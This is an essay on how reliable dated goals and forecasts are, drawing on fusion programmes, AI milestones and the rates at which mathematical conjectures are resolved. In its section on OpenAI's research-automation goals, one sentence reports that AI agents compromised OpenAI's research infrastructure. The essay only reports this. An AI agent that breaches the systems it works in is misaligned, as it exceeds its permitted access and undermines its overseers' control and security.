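Its successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), was much more careful. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five schedules, called Logics, for reaching a demonstration reactor that industry could readily scale up. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from fiscal 1978 until the reactor starts.

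| Schedule | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | arbitrary level, for basic research | possibly never | not given |
| Logic II | moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | all reasonable requests met | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

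A slower programme would not have saved money overall, because it would have paid running costs for longer. The planners treated Logic III as the reference case. Even with its budget, they thought a tokamak reactor might come as early as 1995 if experiments went well or as late as 2005 if they went badly. If results up to 1979 were poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no reactor date for that case.

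The administration chose a slower, cheaper pace, and officials told Congress that the reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. According to Rowberg, the committee in charge called this delay unacceptable and told the agency to aim for the late 1990s.

Congress then passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act (*Public Law 96-386*, 1980), which called for an engineering test device by 1990 at the latest. A demonstration plant was to follow "at the turn of the twenty-first century" (U.S. Code, 2010), which President Jimmy Carter took to mean 2000 (Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*). Physics Today reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. GAO, the congressional audit office, later pointed out that the 1990 device was supposed to follow a demonstration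 of breakeven, which nobody had achieved as of 1980.

Congress did not appropriate the money that the Act authorised, and nobody built either machine. By about 1984 the department was telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. In *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, in March 1990, the heads of several American fusion laboratories proposed 2020 as the date for a demonstration plant, provided that annual budgets rose to about $600 million. Dean (2004) reports in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that an official advisory panel recommended 2025 the same year. The department adopted that date but gave it up in the mid-1990s, when Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third and told the department to concentrate on the science. By 2000 the department had no target date.

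Between 1980 and 1990, the official date for a demonstration plant moved from 2000 to 2025, slipping by an average of two and a half years per year.

### Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a fuel pellet. Its goal was ignition, which came to mean producing more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. In 2004 Dean gave the expected date as around 2010. The managers later aimed for September 2012 and missed that date too. The facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5.

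Construction began in 1997, so the slippage ratio is about 2 using the 2010 date. This understates the slippage, because the lasers were originally due in the early 2000s and were not ready until 2009. Money was less of a problem here than for the tokamaks, since the nuclear weapons programme paid for the facility. Much of the delay after 2009 came from physics, because the pellets did not compress as well as the computer models had predicted.

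Ignition was a scientific success but far from a power plant. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, about 100 times the energy the pellet released.

### How ITER can be both early and 17 years late

ITER's construction began in 2010, with first plasma (the first test of the machine with hot gas inside) due in 2018. In 2016 its governing council moved that to 2025. Under a new plan announced in June 2024, ITER is to begin fusion experiments with deuterium in 2035. ITER was therefore eight years away in 2010, nine years away in 2016 and eleven years away in 2024. (The 2035 milestone is more demanding than the old first plasma, which would have been a brief test in an incomplete machine, so the last figure somewhat overstates the slip.)

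In July 2026 engineers lowered the sixth of nine sections of ITER's reactor core into place, and World Nuclear News reported that they were almost six months ahead of schedule. That lead was against a revised schedule. If ITER keeps it and starts its deuterium experiments six months early, its slippage ratio would be about 0.95 measured from the 2024 plan and about 3.1 measured from 2010.

This kind of rebaselining is honest. Engineers need a schedule they can still meet, and a plan that ends in 2018 would not help them manage a building site in 2026. The recent progress is good evidence that assembly is going better than it used to, but it doesn't show how reliable ITER's first date was.

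### Helion's contract with Microsoft

Private companies now set the earliest dates. Helion, an American company backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from Orion, its first commercial plant, by 2028. Almost all other developers are aiming for the 2030s or later.

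Helion has since weakened both promises, Neuhauser (2026) reported in September in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. The stated goal for Polaris is now only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it makes. Helion said that the term "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, although other developers commonly use it. Helion also removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says there that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining them.

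Helion executive Jackie Siebens said publicly that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. That alone does not break the earlier promise, which allowed time to build up to full power. The change from producing electricity to beginning operations matters more. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply any electricity by then. Helion might therefore meet its contract and still miss the date most people think it promised.

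The physicists Timothée Nicolas and Karl Lackner published papers in 2026 that cast doubt on Helion's approach. Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion replied that it can recover energy much more efficiently than such estimates assume. A week after Neuhauser's article, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that investors had put another $35 million into the company.

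An early date helps a company attract investors, and Neuhauser thinks Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. Funded companies' dates may also be early because investors favour the companies with the earliest honest estimates.

| Goal | Set by | First date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that fusion is feasible | 1967 | about 1978 | missed |
| Engineering test device (Congress) | 1980 | 1990 | never built |
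| Demonstration plant (Congress) | 1980 | 2000 | never built |
| Demonstration plant (Department of Energy) | 1990 | 2025 | dropped in the mid-1990s |
| Ignition with lasers | 2004 | about 2010 | December 2022 |
| ITER's first plasma | 2010 | 2018 | now 2035 |
| Net electricity from Polaris | 2021 | 2024 | missed, then reworded |
| Electricity for Microsoft | 2023 | 2028 | not yet due |

The sponsors missed the target dates for all seven goals that have come due. The first four in the table all belonged to the American magnetic fusion programme, so the seven are not independent tests. Ignition is the only goal anyone has reached since.

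### Whether the forecasts are getting better

Some researchers think the joke about fusion is out of date. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far off fusion was. These contained 23 estimates for a first demonstration plant and 26 for a first commercial one. The paper concludes that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now, and that progress is accelerating.

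They fitted a straight line and a curve to each set of estimates. In the straight-line fits, the expected wait fell by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant (a slope of −0.25) and by 4.3 years per decade for a commercial plant (−0.43). One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the regression table and the next sentence give them correctly.

If forecasters have the date right, the wait should fall by ten years per decade. It has fallen by less than that, which Takeda and colleagues treat as progress, but which means the predicted date has receded. Someone who says in year t that fusion is A years away is predicting the year t + A, so if A changes by s each year, the predicted date moves by 1 + s years per year. With a slope of −0.43, the expected date of a commercial plant receded by 0.57 years per year, or 5.7 years per decade. With a slope of −0.25, the date of a demonstration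 plant receded by 7.5 years per decade. These rates are about the same as those for the Artemis landing and polio eradication.

Neither slope differs significantly from zero, the value the joke implies (p = 0.17 for commercial plants and 0.21 for demonstration plants). The published figures imply standard errors of about 0.30 for commercial plants and 0.19 for demonstration plants. The slope for demonstration plants is almost four standard errors from −1, the slope expected if the date were fixed, so chance is a poor explanation for why the date receded. The slope for commercial plants is only 1.9 standard errors from −1, so the data do not quite rule out a fixed date.

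The curves fit better, explaining 34% and 45% of the variation, compared with 7% and 8% for the straight lines. The four headline figures come from the curve for demonstration plants. If we count back from 2022, they imply these dates:

| Year of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date receded by 19 years in the first decade, by almost 10 in the second, and not at all in the third. The third decade best supports the optimists, because the expected wait fell by a year with each year that passed.

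The evidence is not strong, though. Only one of the estimates for a demonstration plant is from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 depends almost entirely on one publication. If we extend the curve, the wait reaches zero in about 2031, but the curve's value for 2022 implies a date of about 2040. The researchers acknowledge that their search was not systematic.

They also counted about a dozen publications that merely repeated the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, because they assumed that writers choose a number they believe. In the versions they quote, the number is 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and usually 30 after that. Some of the apparent progress towards a commercial plant therefore comes from changes in the number used in the joke.

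A predicted date can be wrong even if it has stopped receding. One of the 2016 publications said commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away, which would have been this year. Takeda and colleagues attribute much of the optimism around 2020 to private companies, and most of those companies' target dates have not yet arrived.

### How much the missing money explains

People usually defend the early fusion forecasters by saying that their dates depended on funding that never came. The 1976 planners stated this condition clearly, and the budgets Congress approved fell far short of it. The budget figures are in millions of 1978 dollars, with the actual budgets converted using Rowberg's inflation adjustment.

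| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 190 |

From 1978 to 1998 Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, 29% of what Logic III required. The budget started slightly above Logic II, but ten years later it was less than a quarter of Logic III. It ended closest to Logic I, under which the planners had warned that a practical system might never be built. Counting 1998 as a failed forecast would be unfair, since the planners had correctly described what would happen without the money.

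The planners might have missed their date even with more money. Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, argues that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a test reactor proposed for the early 1990s. He may be right, but the machines that were built were also late. The planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982, a slippage ratio of about 1.3 measured from the date of the plan. Congress had expected it to demonstrate breakeven, but its operators did not use the necessary mixture of deuterium and tritium until 1993, and they reached a gain of only about 0.3. The National Ignition Facility reached ignition 12 years later than expected, and Helion missed its date for Polaris despite having plenty of private money.

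A demonstration plant would also have needed much more than a higher gain. Engineers would have had to refuel the reaction, remove its waste and turn the energy into electricity, and Rowberg expected those problems to be as hard as the physics. According to Rowberg, the fusion power that tokamaks produced had risen nearly a trillionfold in 30 years. Going from a gain of 0.6 to 10 looks easy by comparison, but it would not have solved the engineering problems. The Human Genome Project could extrapolate from its growing output because the same kind of work would finish most of the job, whereas a fusion programme has to solve different problems at each stage.

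More money would almost certainly have brought a demonstration plant closer. Judging by the machines that were funded, the plant would probably still have been late, though we cannot tell by how much.

Budget cuts caused some of the delay, and the forecasters' missed dates in turn made Congress less willing to fund fusion. Congress lost interest partly because the energy crisis of the 1970s had ended, but Rowberg also sees a turning point when its members realised that a commercial plant was decades away. In 1989 they complained that the date kept receding, and over the next decade they cut the budget again.

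The 1976 plan, the 1980 Act and the 1990 proposals all depended on large budget increases, and Congress did not provide the required amount for any of them. A forecaster in 1990 who knew that the first two had been underfunded should have put the chance of a demonstration plant by 2025 well below what it would have been with full funding.

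## Dated promises and predictions in AI since 1956

For decades, AI milestones arrived later than forecast, much as fusion milestones did. Since 2025, AI has reached some milestones years earlier than forecasters expected. Some of the dates were goals, set by people who planned to do the work and controlled how much money and effort went into it. Others were forecasts of what the whole field would achieve, over which the forecaster had little control. Only the goals belong in a base rate for dated goals, but the forecasts show how well experts can predict when a discovery will happen.

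### What the Dartmouth proposal promised

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. People often say that the workshop's organisers promised human-level AI in one summer. A 2024 University of Sydney article, for example, describes them as confident of solving machine intelligence "in a single summer". Even Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, said in a talk that they were basically predicting "AGI or near-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) within a few months.

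In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if the right scientists worked on it together for a summer. They did not promise to solve any of them. The retelling that they did may come from their conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but that conjecture is about what is possible and has no date.

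John McCarthy, who had the idea for the workshop, privately hoped for more. Fifty years later, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized". The popular story is therefore close to one organiser's hope, but not to what the group told its funder, the Rockefeller Foundation.

The summer was a disappointment. *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987) reports that the organisers asked for $15,000 and got $7,500, which came so late that most people already had summer plans. The participants came for short periods at different times, kept to their own research and wrote no joint report. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had developed it before they arrived. Marvin Minsky suggested a way for a program to prove theorems in geometry, and an IBM researcher had it working by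 1959. Newell and Simon's methods also helped lead McCarthy to Lisp, which was the main programming language of AI for decades.

McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager", so a strict scorer would probably count the goal as missed, although "significant advance" is vague enough to argue about. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh classify the proposal as a plan, a claim about what will happen if somebody carries it out. Nobody carried this one out, because the ten people never spent two months working together. As with the cancelled Moon programmes, that matters when assessing the organisers' technical judgement, but not when asking how often such goals are met.

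### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In a lecture in November 1957, printed the following year, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture. Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence, because their theorem-proving program had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics (Colton, *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*). For one of these theorems, the program had found a more elegant proof than the book's.

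| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | May 1997 | 4.0 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts | 3.9 or 6.9 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | perhaps the late 1990s | about 4 |
| Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about programs | never | none |

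The chess prediction is the easiest to score. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's highest-rated player, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) report in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* that it could examine 200 million positions a second, though Simon and Munakata thought better chess knowledge explained most of its improvement over the previous year. The match was not for the official title, and Crocker (1997) argued in *Re*, a mailing-list post, that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. If we count the prediction as fulfilled only when a program beat the undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in December 2006, the ratio is 4.9.

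Whether the prediction about a theorem came true depends on the meaning of "discover" and "important". In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof and the computer only checked about 1,500 cases. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had defeated mathematicians for more than 60 years. EQP found the proof itself after searching for eight days, although people had already found simpler conditions that would be enough to prove the conjecture. Colton accepted that the result was important, but Robbins had proposed the statement, so Colton concluded in about 2002 that no computer had yet both discovered and proved an important theorem.

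That standard seems too strict. When someone settles an old conjecture, mathematicians credit them with a new theorem, even if someone else posed the question. By this looser standard, the Robbins proof qualifies. If the problem must also be one that mathematicians in general cared about, the first clear success came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

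It is harder to say when the prediction about music came true. A computer at the University of Illinois was composing in 1957, and Simon told his audience that a competent judge found the result interesting. Forty years later, listeners at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for Bach. But listeners mistaking an imitation for Bach is not quite the same as critics finding a computer's music valuable.

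The psychology prediction was as much about how researchers would work as about computers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Simon regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories. Many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories are still not programs.

On a strict count, none of the four predictions came true in time. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. This is reasonable if the purpose was to say what computers would eventually do, but anyone who had relied on the predictions to plan for 1967 would have been badly misled.

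Dated predictions of human-level AI came after the Dartmouth proposal. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man could do within 20 years. People wrongly attribute a similar prediction to the proposal itself.

### Programmes with dates and money

A commenter on Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's case study suggested comparing the Dartmouth plan with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's Fifth Generation. Japan's trade ministry began that project in 1982 and gave it ten years to produce computers that could reason from stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. The ministry spent about $400 million, and by 1992 its researchers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly. But these machines could not hold a conversation or reason well outside narrow tasks, and ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers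 wanted specialised ones. The hardware could be called a partial success, but the project missed its goal for machine intelligence.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, had more success with a narrower goal. It offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. DARPA could set the date of the race but couldn't ensure that anyone would finish, and the best vehicle got just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 19 months later, in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

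The teams succeeded in 2005, only a year after they had failed, but their success gave little indication of when armies would use such vehicles. In 2000 Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces fell far short of it.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether human-level AI, like fusion in the joke, is always predicted to be the same number of years away. Of the 257 predictions they used, all made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Of the 95 dates, 34 (36%) were between 16 and 25 years ahead, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters favour dates about 15 to 25 years away.

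Fifteen of the dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. The success rate had to be zero, because any prediction of human-level AI that comes due before human-level AI exists is wrong, however good the forecasters are. The predictions that come due first are also the most optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. After the correction, 54% of predictions by researchers working on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 36% overall. The original study found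 the same overall share in a narrower range, so the clustering now looks weaker.

A cleaned version of the data from AI Impacts (2015) gives some support to the joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the number of years it gave until human-level AI was only 0.13. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, later predictions would have given shorter waits. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so this is a weak test.

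AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. A likely reason is that people with exciting views are more inclined to announce them. Public predictions would then tend to be too early even if experts as a group were unbiased.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that mostly takes effort and money, but not "insight". Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

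AI began settling well-known conjectures in 2026, sooner than most people had expected. *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* is a small play-money prediction market about a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2025 its traders gave AI a 13% chance of solving any of them before 2027, and did not put the chance above half until 2030. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to another problem on the list, the Jacobian conjecture, in higher dimensions. The first result took about seven months, or 0.13 times the roughly four and a half years to the traders' even-chance date.

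An event with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight, so the Jacobian result alone would prove little. But by August, according to Understanding AI, OpenAI had also announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had "solved ten major open problems", although these may not have been on the traders' list.

Some experts also underestimated AI's progress. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in an interview published by March 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group, that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easy or medium questions in the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. He doubted that the models had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. Litt was mainly describing the models of the time, but he expected AI to settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. The unit distance result that came in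 May was far more than mildly interesting.

People probably make these errors partly because they judge a technology by what it can do now. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians are often tempted to do this and to ignore where it is heading. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, noted that people had first said AI would never do mathematics and then that it would never do research mathematics. Similarly, the sequencing centres' output in 1998 was a poor guide to how soon they would finish the human genome.

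These forecasts are examples of error, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI forecasts are now too slow. They do show that the old habit of adding years to any predicted date in AI can give badly wrong results. They also concern problems that can be stated precisely and have proofs that others can check, which is not true of every goal in AI.

### OpenAI's dates for automating its own research

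In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The dates are better understood as goals, because OpenAI decides how much staff and computing power to put into the work.

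OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

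Human interns need help too, so it seems fair to count OpenAI's goal as met, with a slippage ratio of about 1. But OpenAI defined the goal, measured the result and announced it. The Dartmouth project, the Fifth Generation, the 2004 desert race and the 2015 target for unmanned vehicles all missed their first dates, so this is the only one of the five AI goals met on time. Five hand-picked cases are too few to give a reliable success rate.

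The 2028 goal is much harder. According to Fortune (2026), the system would have to set its own research questions. In 2026, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI could also miss the date deliberately. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it has said it will slow down or stop again if the risks become unacceptable.

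## How long open mathematical conjectures take to be resolved

Mathematicians seldom promise to prove a conjecture by a set date, so there are few deadlines to check. But there are good records of when someone posed a conjecture (a statement that people suspect is true but have not proved) and when someone settled it with a proof or a counterexample. We can use these records to estimate the chance that an open conjecture will be settled in a given year (the hazard rate), which serves as a base rate for one kind of discovery goal. For well-known conjectures, it was about 1% a year for decades. Then, in the second half of 2026, AI systems and mathematicians working with them settled about a third of the most-discussed open problems.

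### Two estimates from Wikipedia

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, dated 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list. By January 2012 mathematicians had solved 60 of these, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette included the open conjectures in their analysis because using only the solved ones would underestimate how long conjectures take to resolve.

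The number of new conjectures each year was growing by about 2% annually, so many on the list were recent and had had little time to be resolved. To account for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists that grew at the same pace, gave each conjecture a random waiting time, and adjusted the distribution of waiting times until the simulated lists resembled the real one. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, equivalent to an average wait of 100 years, fitted well.

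If the number of new conjectures made each year grows by 2% annually, and each open one has a 1% chance of being solved in any year, the share solved settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. In the data Hisano and Sornette fitted, the share was 42 out of 122, or 34%. They had left out waits of under 20 years because many of those seemed to be missing from the list. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and they warned that they couldn't draw a firm conclusion because they had too little data and mathematics had changed too much over the period.

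AI Impacts compiled its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the share still open at each age. The method goes through the waiting times from shortest to longest. Each time a conjecture is resolved, it reduces the estimate by a proportion of 1/n, where n is the number of conjectures still open at that age. Unresolved conjectures are counted up to their present age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely.

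Hisano and Sornette's earlier estimate is a mean of 100 years, while AI Impacts' is a half-life of 117 years. If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate, a half-life of 117 years is equivalent to a mean of 169 years. Conjectures were therefore resolved about 1.7 times as fast in Hisano and Sornette's estimate as in AI Impacts'.

The difference between the two rates hardly matters to someone with a deadline. The chance of solving a particular famous conjecture within four years is 1 − e^(−0.04), or 3.9%, at the higher rate of 1% a year, and 2.3% at the lower one. An even chance would require a rate of 17% a year, 17 times the higher estimate. These figures apply only to a conjecture chosen in advance. At the higher rate, the chance that at least one of 20 such conjectures is solved within four years is 55%, so it is easy to find a success afterwards.

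### P versus NP by 2024

The P versus NP problem, posed in 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41% chance that someone would solve it by 2024. This is 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of a solution within 53 years at a constant rate of 0.01 per year.

The 41% figure is the chance of a solution within 53 years of the problem being posed, but by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of them. About 34 of the 41 percentage points come from those years, so a forecast made in 2012 should have left them out. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, a problem that has been open for decades is as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one. The chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was therefore 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

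Hisano and Sornette write that their figure also accounts for the growing number of mathematicians, but the formula gives 41% without any growth. Even if this growth had raised the hazard rate by 2% a year from 2012, the chance of a solution by 2024 would have been only about 13%.

They were revisiting an estimate of roughly 50% that Arbesman and Courtland had published in *New Scientist* in December 2010. It was based on the waiting times of 18 solved problems. A reader objected on the magazine's website that this left out every unsolved problem, which is the censoring error. The estimate also seems to have counted from 1971, since a median wait of 53 years from then gives an even chance by 2024.

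Hisano and Sornette called the 50% estimate "rather optimistic but still of the right order of magnitude". The corrected figure is less than a quarter of that. P versus NP is still open, but this is only weak evidence for the correction, because an event with a 41% chance is also more likely not to happen.

### Which conjectures people remember

Conjectures usually become famous by staying unsolved for a long time, and people forget many that are solved within a few years. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list of conjectures was missing a large number that had taken between a few years and a few decades to solve. Conjectures on lists of famous problems therefore tend to have taken longer to solve than conjectures in general.

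Solutions to mathematical problems are easily lost, as some of those posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show. Erdős posed more than a thousand, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 problems the site listed as open. In January 2026 the team announced that it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

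Less famous problems also seem to get solved faster. From January 2024 to August 2025, before AI was solving many of them, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved in a catalogue that had grown to nearly 1,000. That is about 7% of the catalogue a year, though some of the solutions were already years old and the website drew attention to the problems.

Memory can also bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was eventually solved, which would make waits look too short. Neither bias matters much for a forecast about a problem like P versus NP, which is famous, old and open. For a question posed last year, a resolution rate from Wikipedia is probably too low.

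The number of mathematicians has also grown, which should have led to each conjecture being resolved sooner. But the supply of conjectures grew at about the same pace as the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a rough (and probably low) stand-in for the growth in mathematicians. If the number of mathematicians per conjecture stayed about the same, a constant hazard rate is plausible. A critic had already pointed out in *New Scientist* in February 2011 that past waits might not be a good guide to future ones because mathematicians' tools were improving too, and this improvement turned out to matter far more than any of the biases.

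### The solutions of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of an unpredictable insight. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that it was one of 32 problems resolved in six months, out of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

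If 32 of 100 problems fall in half a year, 68% survive, and the hazard rate is −ln(0.68)/0.5, or about 0.77 a year. (With rates this high, the rate is no longer close to the probability. The chance of a solution within one year is 54%.)

| Problems | Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia conjectures, to 2012 | 0.010 | 69 years | 3.9% |
| Wikipedia conjectures, to 2020 | 0.0059 | 117 years | 2.3% |
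| 100 most-discussed problems, second half of 2026 | 0.77 | 11 months | 95% |

The new rate is 77 times Hisano and Sornette's and 130 times AI Impacts'. It is somewhat inflated, because anyone who measures a surge in solutions after noticing it will choose the months with the most solutions. But even if none of the 100 problems had been solved in the six months before those measured, the rate over the whole year would be 0.39, still 39 times Hisano and Sornette's.

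The old rate had been about right until then. From 1992 to 2025, at most 31 of the most-discussed problems were resolved, or roughly 1% a year if the list always held about 100. A forecaster using that rate in mid-2026 would have expected half a problem to be resolved by December. The actual number was 32, and bad luck cannot explain a gap that large.

AI's success was also not due to choosing easy problems. Counterexamples, which can be quicker to find than proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. The solved problems were also important. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is infeasible to find even slightly better approximations than today's methods give. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz,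 Aaronson's wife, had been working towards a proof for as long as they had known each other.

### How many problems AI tried

A list of solved problems gives no success rate unless we know how many others the same systems failed to solve. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complained that AI companies refused to disclose their negative results. The following month, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems.

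The manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of those problems (9%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, roughly 6% of those it tried.

This 6% is a rate per attempt, not per year, and the attempts were short. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI could try the other 3,600 again with more computing power or a better model, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it would solve.

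Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models, among the October results. That is 18%, twice the share for the whole set. But OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems. It said that one of the most striking results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is the best source for a success rate from outside the companies. Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the unsolved Erdős problems he considered significant and difficult, and he chose 68. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more.

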